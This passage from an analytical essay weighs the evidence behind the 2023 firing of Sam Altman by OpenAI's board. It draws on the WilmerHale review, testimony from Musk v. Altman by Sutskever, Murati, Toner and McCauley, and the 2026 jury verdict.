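The main reason for doubt is that the new directors had a strong interest in the outcome. Robison (2024) recounts that Taylor became chair through the deal that resolved the crisis. That deal depended on Altman's return, and if the review had found that he lied to the board, the new directors would have been in the same position that had just led their predecessors to lose their seats. Taylor and D'Angelo also had business ties to OpenAI. O'Brien and Hadero noted that Taylor's start-up, Sierra, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, both ran chatbots that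 relied partly on OpenAI's technology.

WilmerHale had recently drawn criticism for coaching two university presidents before a congressional hearing, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* presented the inquiry as a test for the firm. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at another firm, told Bloomberg Law that the inquiry "feels more like a showpiece" meant to reassure investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He was commenting as an outsider, however, and the scrutiny also gave WilmerHale a reason to be careful.

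The findings that favoured the prior board are the most credible, because the Special Committee had no obvious motive to invent them. The findings that helped Altman deserve more caution, as does the committee's decision about what to leave out. WilmerHale wrote to a client, and the public has only that client's account of what the firm found.

### Is there a full report?

OpenAI mentions only briefings to the Special Committee, though many people have assumed that the company is holding back a longer document. O'Brien and Hadero wrote in 2024 that OpenAI "did not release the full report". Toner and McCauley made the same complaint in The Economist, but they had left the board before the review began, so WilmerHale did not report to them. Law firms sometimes deliver sensitive findings orally, partly because opponents in a lawsuit can try to obtain a written report.

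The question came up indirectly in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. In February 2026 Musk asked the court to keep the review from the jury. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury in April Trial* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported his argument that OpenAI wanted to present a one-sided summary while limiting his side's ability to examine the review's scope and independence. He also argued that jurors might defer to a prominent law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves. Musk had his own reasons for attacking the review, since he was suing OpenAI and runs a competing AI company. His objection is still fair, because nobody can check the review's conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

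Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed to keep the review out. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 25 March, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She was concerned that describing the review's scope or nature would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not find that the review was biased or wrong.

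Musk had attached five exhibits to his request: a set of resolutions, OpenAI's press release about the results, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None was a report by WilmerHale, but this is only weak evidence that no report exists, because OpenAI could have withheld one as a confidential communication with its lawyers. Neither the order nor OpenAI's summary establishes whether one exists. The judge saw no basis for admitting any of the five exhibits, so the jury would have to judge the firing from the testimony and records of the people involved.

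## Sworn testimony and internal records from Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. He wanted $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit and wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so the firing five years later had little to do with any promise to him. The firing became evidence because the case depended partly on whether jurors would believe Altman. Judge Gonzalez Rogers made this point when she sent the case to trial, according to Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which draws on thousands of pages of evidence made public that January.

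Both sides had an interest in how the firing looked. Musk owns a competing AI business, xAI, and his lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. OpenAI stood to gain if the directors looked inexperienced or partial to Anthropic, and its lawyer questioned Sutskever about both. Murati and Sutskever have since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had a lot to lose by damaging its chief executive, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible.

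### Sutskever's memo

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed sending the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman before the firing. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever said the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots after he told them his concerns. He thought they should fire Altman. He withheld the memo from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the directors by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

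The independent directors had 52 pages of written evidence, though its quality varied. The staff letter had left open whether the board had any.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns. Sutskever's lawyer had earlier called it "categorically false" that Sutskever had approached the board. Sutskever's own testimony is closer to Toner's version. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Sutskever had been waiting for a moment when the board's make-up would allow it, and Sutskever confirmed this under oath. That moment came after several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

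This makes it unlikely that Toner's dispute with Altman over her October 2023 paper caused the firing. Sutskever did not take her side in the dispute. He thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. But his testimony also shows that he, the board's main informant, had wanted Altman gone long before he assembled the evidence. The directors needed to allow for that when they read his memo.

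### What the other witnesses said about candour

Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

In deposition extracts that Heath published, a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that each had contributed to the firing:

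- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not told them that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without DSB review.
- He had not told them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.
- He had falsely claimed that the legal department had exempted a model called GPT-4 Turbo from DSB review.

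McCauley agreed to a lawyer's list of examples, which is weaker evidence than if she had given them unprompted. But she is an especially good witness on Toner's removal, because she knew what she had said to Altman. In 2024 only Toner had made that accusation under her own name. McCauley's testimony also supports Hagey's reporting on the three enhancements, at least on the point that the incident had troubled the board.

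According to Toner's deposition, D'Angelo was at a dinner where other guests asked him how the Startup Fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Altman testified that he had held the fund temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone with equity would have faced tax problems. He said he had never received money from it, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog for The Verge. If he is right, Toner was wrong to testify that he had a "financial stake" in the fund, though the directors still learned that he owned it because of a chance conversation.

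Toner also described an attempt to remove D'Angelo. The board had agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. D'Angelo's company, Quora, only sold access to other companies' models. In April 2023 Altman nevertheless emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, and Brockman then gave a different reason for removing him. Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo first, but later learned that Altman had never really tried to resolve it. She inferred that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to supervise the company more actively. Effective altruism does not explain D'Angelo's vote to fire Altman, but this episode may help to explain it.

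One of Toner's examples is less damaging than she thought, because a board can work with a chief executive who gives up a plan when directors object. Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to rejoin the board. Toner saw this as "total disregard" for the board's independence. But Altman told the directors about the idea and dropped it after three of them objected.

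Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If so, Altman then knew that the directors expected to be told about such things, and any later omissions are harder to excuse. But Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

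Murati had worked with Altman every day and had no such tie to Musk. She testified that Altman was at times deceptive and would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever said Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

### The GPT-4 Turbo allegation

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo shows how evidence reached the board. Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She gave screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in his memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to her about the opinion of "Jason", meaning Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer. The independent directors then read the memo, and McCauley said they "saw screenshots to that effect".

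OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about this part of the memo. Sutskever said he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though he had thought he did at the time. He said he had not since learned anything that changed his view of what happened, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

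Murati's testimony fills part of the gap, because Altman made the statement to her. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked under oath whether he had been telling the truth. The news-summary site Tokenfeed adds, in *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, that she contacted Kwon and made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

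Murati could testify to what Altman had told her but not to what Kwon had told him. Altman may have misunderstood or exaggerated a lawyer's advice, and so given her false information without necessarily lying. The harm was also smaller than Musk's side suggested. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked nonprofit expert David Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review, and Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, according to The Mendocino Voice. Molo's assumption was wrong if Murati did send the model to the DSB.

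The allegation still supports the charge about Altman's candour. A chief executive who wrongly tells his chief technology officer that a safety check is unnecessary creates a serious problem, whatever his intention. The allegation also resembles the one about his statement on the three GPT-4 enhancements. The directors could have tested it by asking Kwon one question. Sutskever did not recall any discussion with them about speaking to the people named in his memo.

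### How the board handled the evidence

Sutskever testified that "the process was rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had voted for the firing himself but had since come to regret the result.

His testimony adds detail to WilmerHale's finding that the board did not conduct a full inquiry. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. His memo claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, based on what Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told Murati and she had told him. He did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not ask Brockman about Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

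Murati and Sutskever were therefore not independent sources for much of what the directors heard. The board also talked to Murati, so it was not relying only on Sutskever's version of her complaints. But the memo's length made the case look broader than it was. The incidents the directors had witnessed themselves, such as Altman's claim about McCauley, were better evidence.

The memo suggested that the directors speak to two other OpenAI employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever didn't know whether they had. Field and Lopatto (2026) report, in an earlier part of *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, that Toner testified the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files, or sought the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers. Secrecy explains most of these omissions, but a director could have looked at a personnel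 file or spoken to McGrew without alerting investors.

The board's biggest practical mistake was relying on Murati without making sure of her support. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed a document on 16 November dismissing Altman and naming her interim chief executive. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, that her concerns were "completely management related", and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. But Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

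Records from the weekend also complicate Murati's account. Early on Monday she texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She was still the first to sign the staff letter, which complained that the board had provided no written evidence. Yet Murati had supplied much of that evidence herself. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She described Murati as "remarkably passive" after the firing.

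Toner had reason to be frustrated, but the directors should have found out before the vote whether Murati would defend their decision. A trial exhibit suggests that they might have misread her. In September 2022, Murati gave Altman a written list of complaints about constant panic, changing priorities and criticism that reached her through other people, and she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She may have wanted him to change rather than leave.

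The directors also did not foresee the staff's reaction. Hagey had reported that Sutskever expected employees to cheer, but Sutskever said under oath that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Altman testified that when the directors told him he was fired, minutes before the announcement, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. He had an obvious reason to say he warned them, but chaos did follow.

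### Anthropic and the mission

OpenAI's lawyer also explored the charge that effective altruism had motivated the board in the deposition. She asked Sutskever about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, the foundation's links to Anthropic's founders, and the talks about merging OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the firing, probably on Saturday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, and others from the company. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive.

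Toner disputed this publicly after the transcript came out. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she said she was not the one who made the call happen, and she disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. In her testimony, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The directors had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.

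The accounts differ little on the directors' attitude. Toner was willing to consider a merger, and Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have taken her interest for support. They differ more on how the talks began. During the crisis, Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to recruit him. That suggests the board's side made the first move, but it does not identify Toner as the one who did.

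Even if Sutskever's account is accurate, the talks are poor evidence of why the directors fired Altman, because they took place afterwards, when the board was looking for a way to keep the company running. The document of 16 November put an OpenAI executive in charge, which would have been an odd choice for directors planning to hand the company to Anthropic. The talks do raise doubts about the directors' judgement, since staff were already angry and a takeover by a rival would probably have made many of them angrier.

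The same distinction applies to Toner's remark about the company's destruction. Sutskever recalled that after the board fired Altman, executives told it that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". She had said in her 2023 interview that the remark was about the nonprofit's duties. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but they disagreed about whether those circumstances had arrived, and his answer at that moment was "definitely 'No'".

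Other evidence gives some support to the charge that the firing was ideological. Before the firing, the board considered four AI safety researchers as new directors: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience, and Toner said he had contributed significantly to a deadlock. McCauley agreed that this had made the board's concerns worse. During the negotiations, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi".

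The directors did care about safety, and they did disagree with Altman over who should oversee it. But Murati's text, her own summary of their position during a crisis, is as consistent with distrust of Altman as with effective altruist doctrine. Sutskever's memo was mostly about lying and mismanagement, and he reached his view independently of the two directors with ties to effective altruism, whom he met infrequently. The testimony about motive largely supports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2025), concluded that the firing was a dispute about lying and management and that effective altruism had served as a scapegoat.

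### Altman's testimony and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He rejected testimony depicting him as dishonest. He said that when the directors fired him, they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He also said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with them.

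A misunderstanding could explain the ChatGPT launch and perhaps the Startup Fund. It is a less convincing explanation of what Altman said about McCauley, and it is harder to accept as a general explanation when colleagues with different interests describe him telling different people contradictory things. Still, none of the witnesses could say what he had intended.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whose testimony to believe. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the time limit had passed for both of his claims, which were that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule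 on the merits of his complaint. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. A ruling on the merits might not have settled it either, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, and the jury could have decided them without considering whether the four directors were right to fire Altman.
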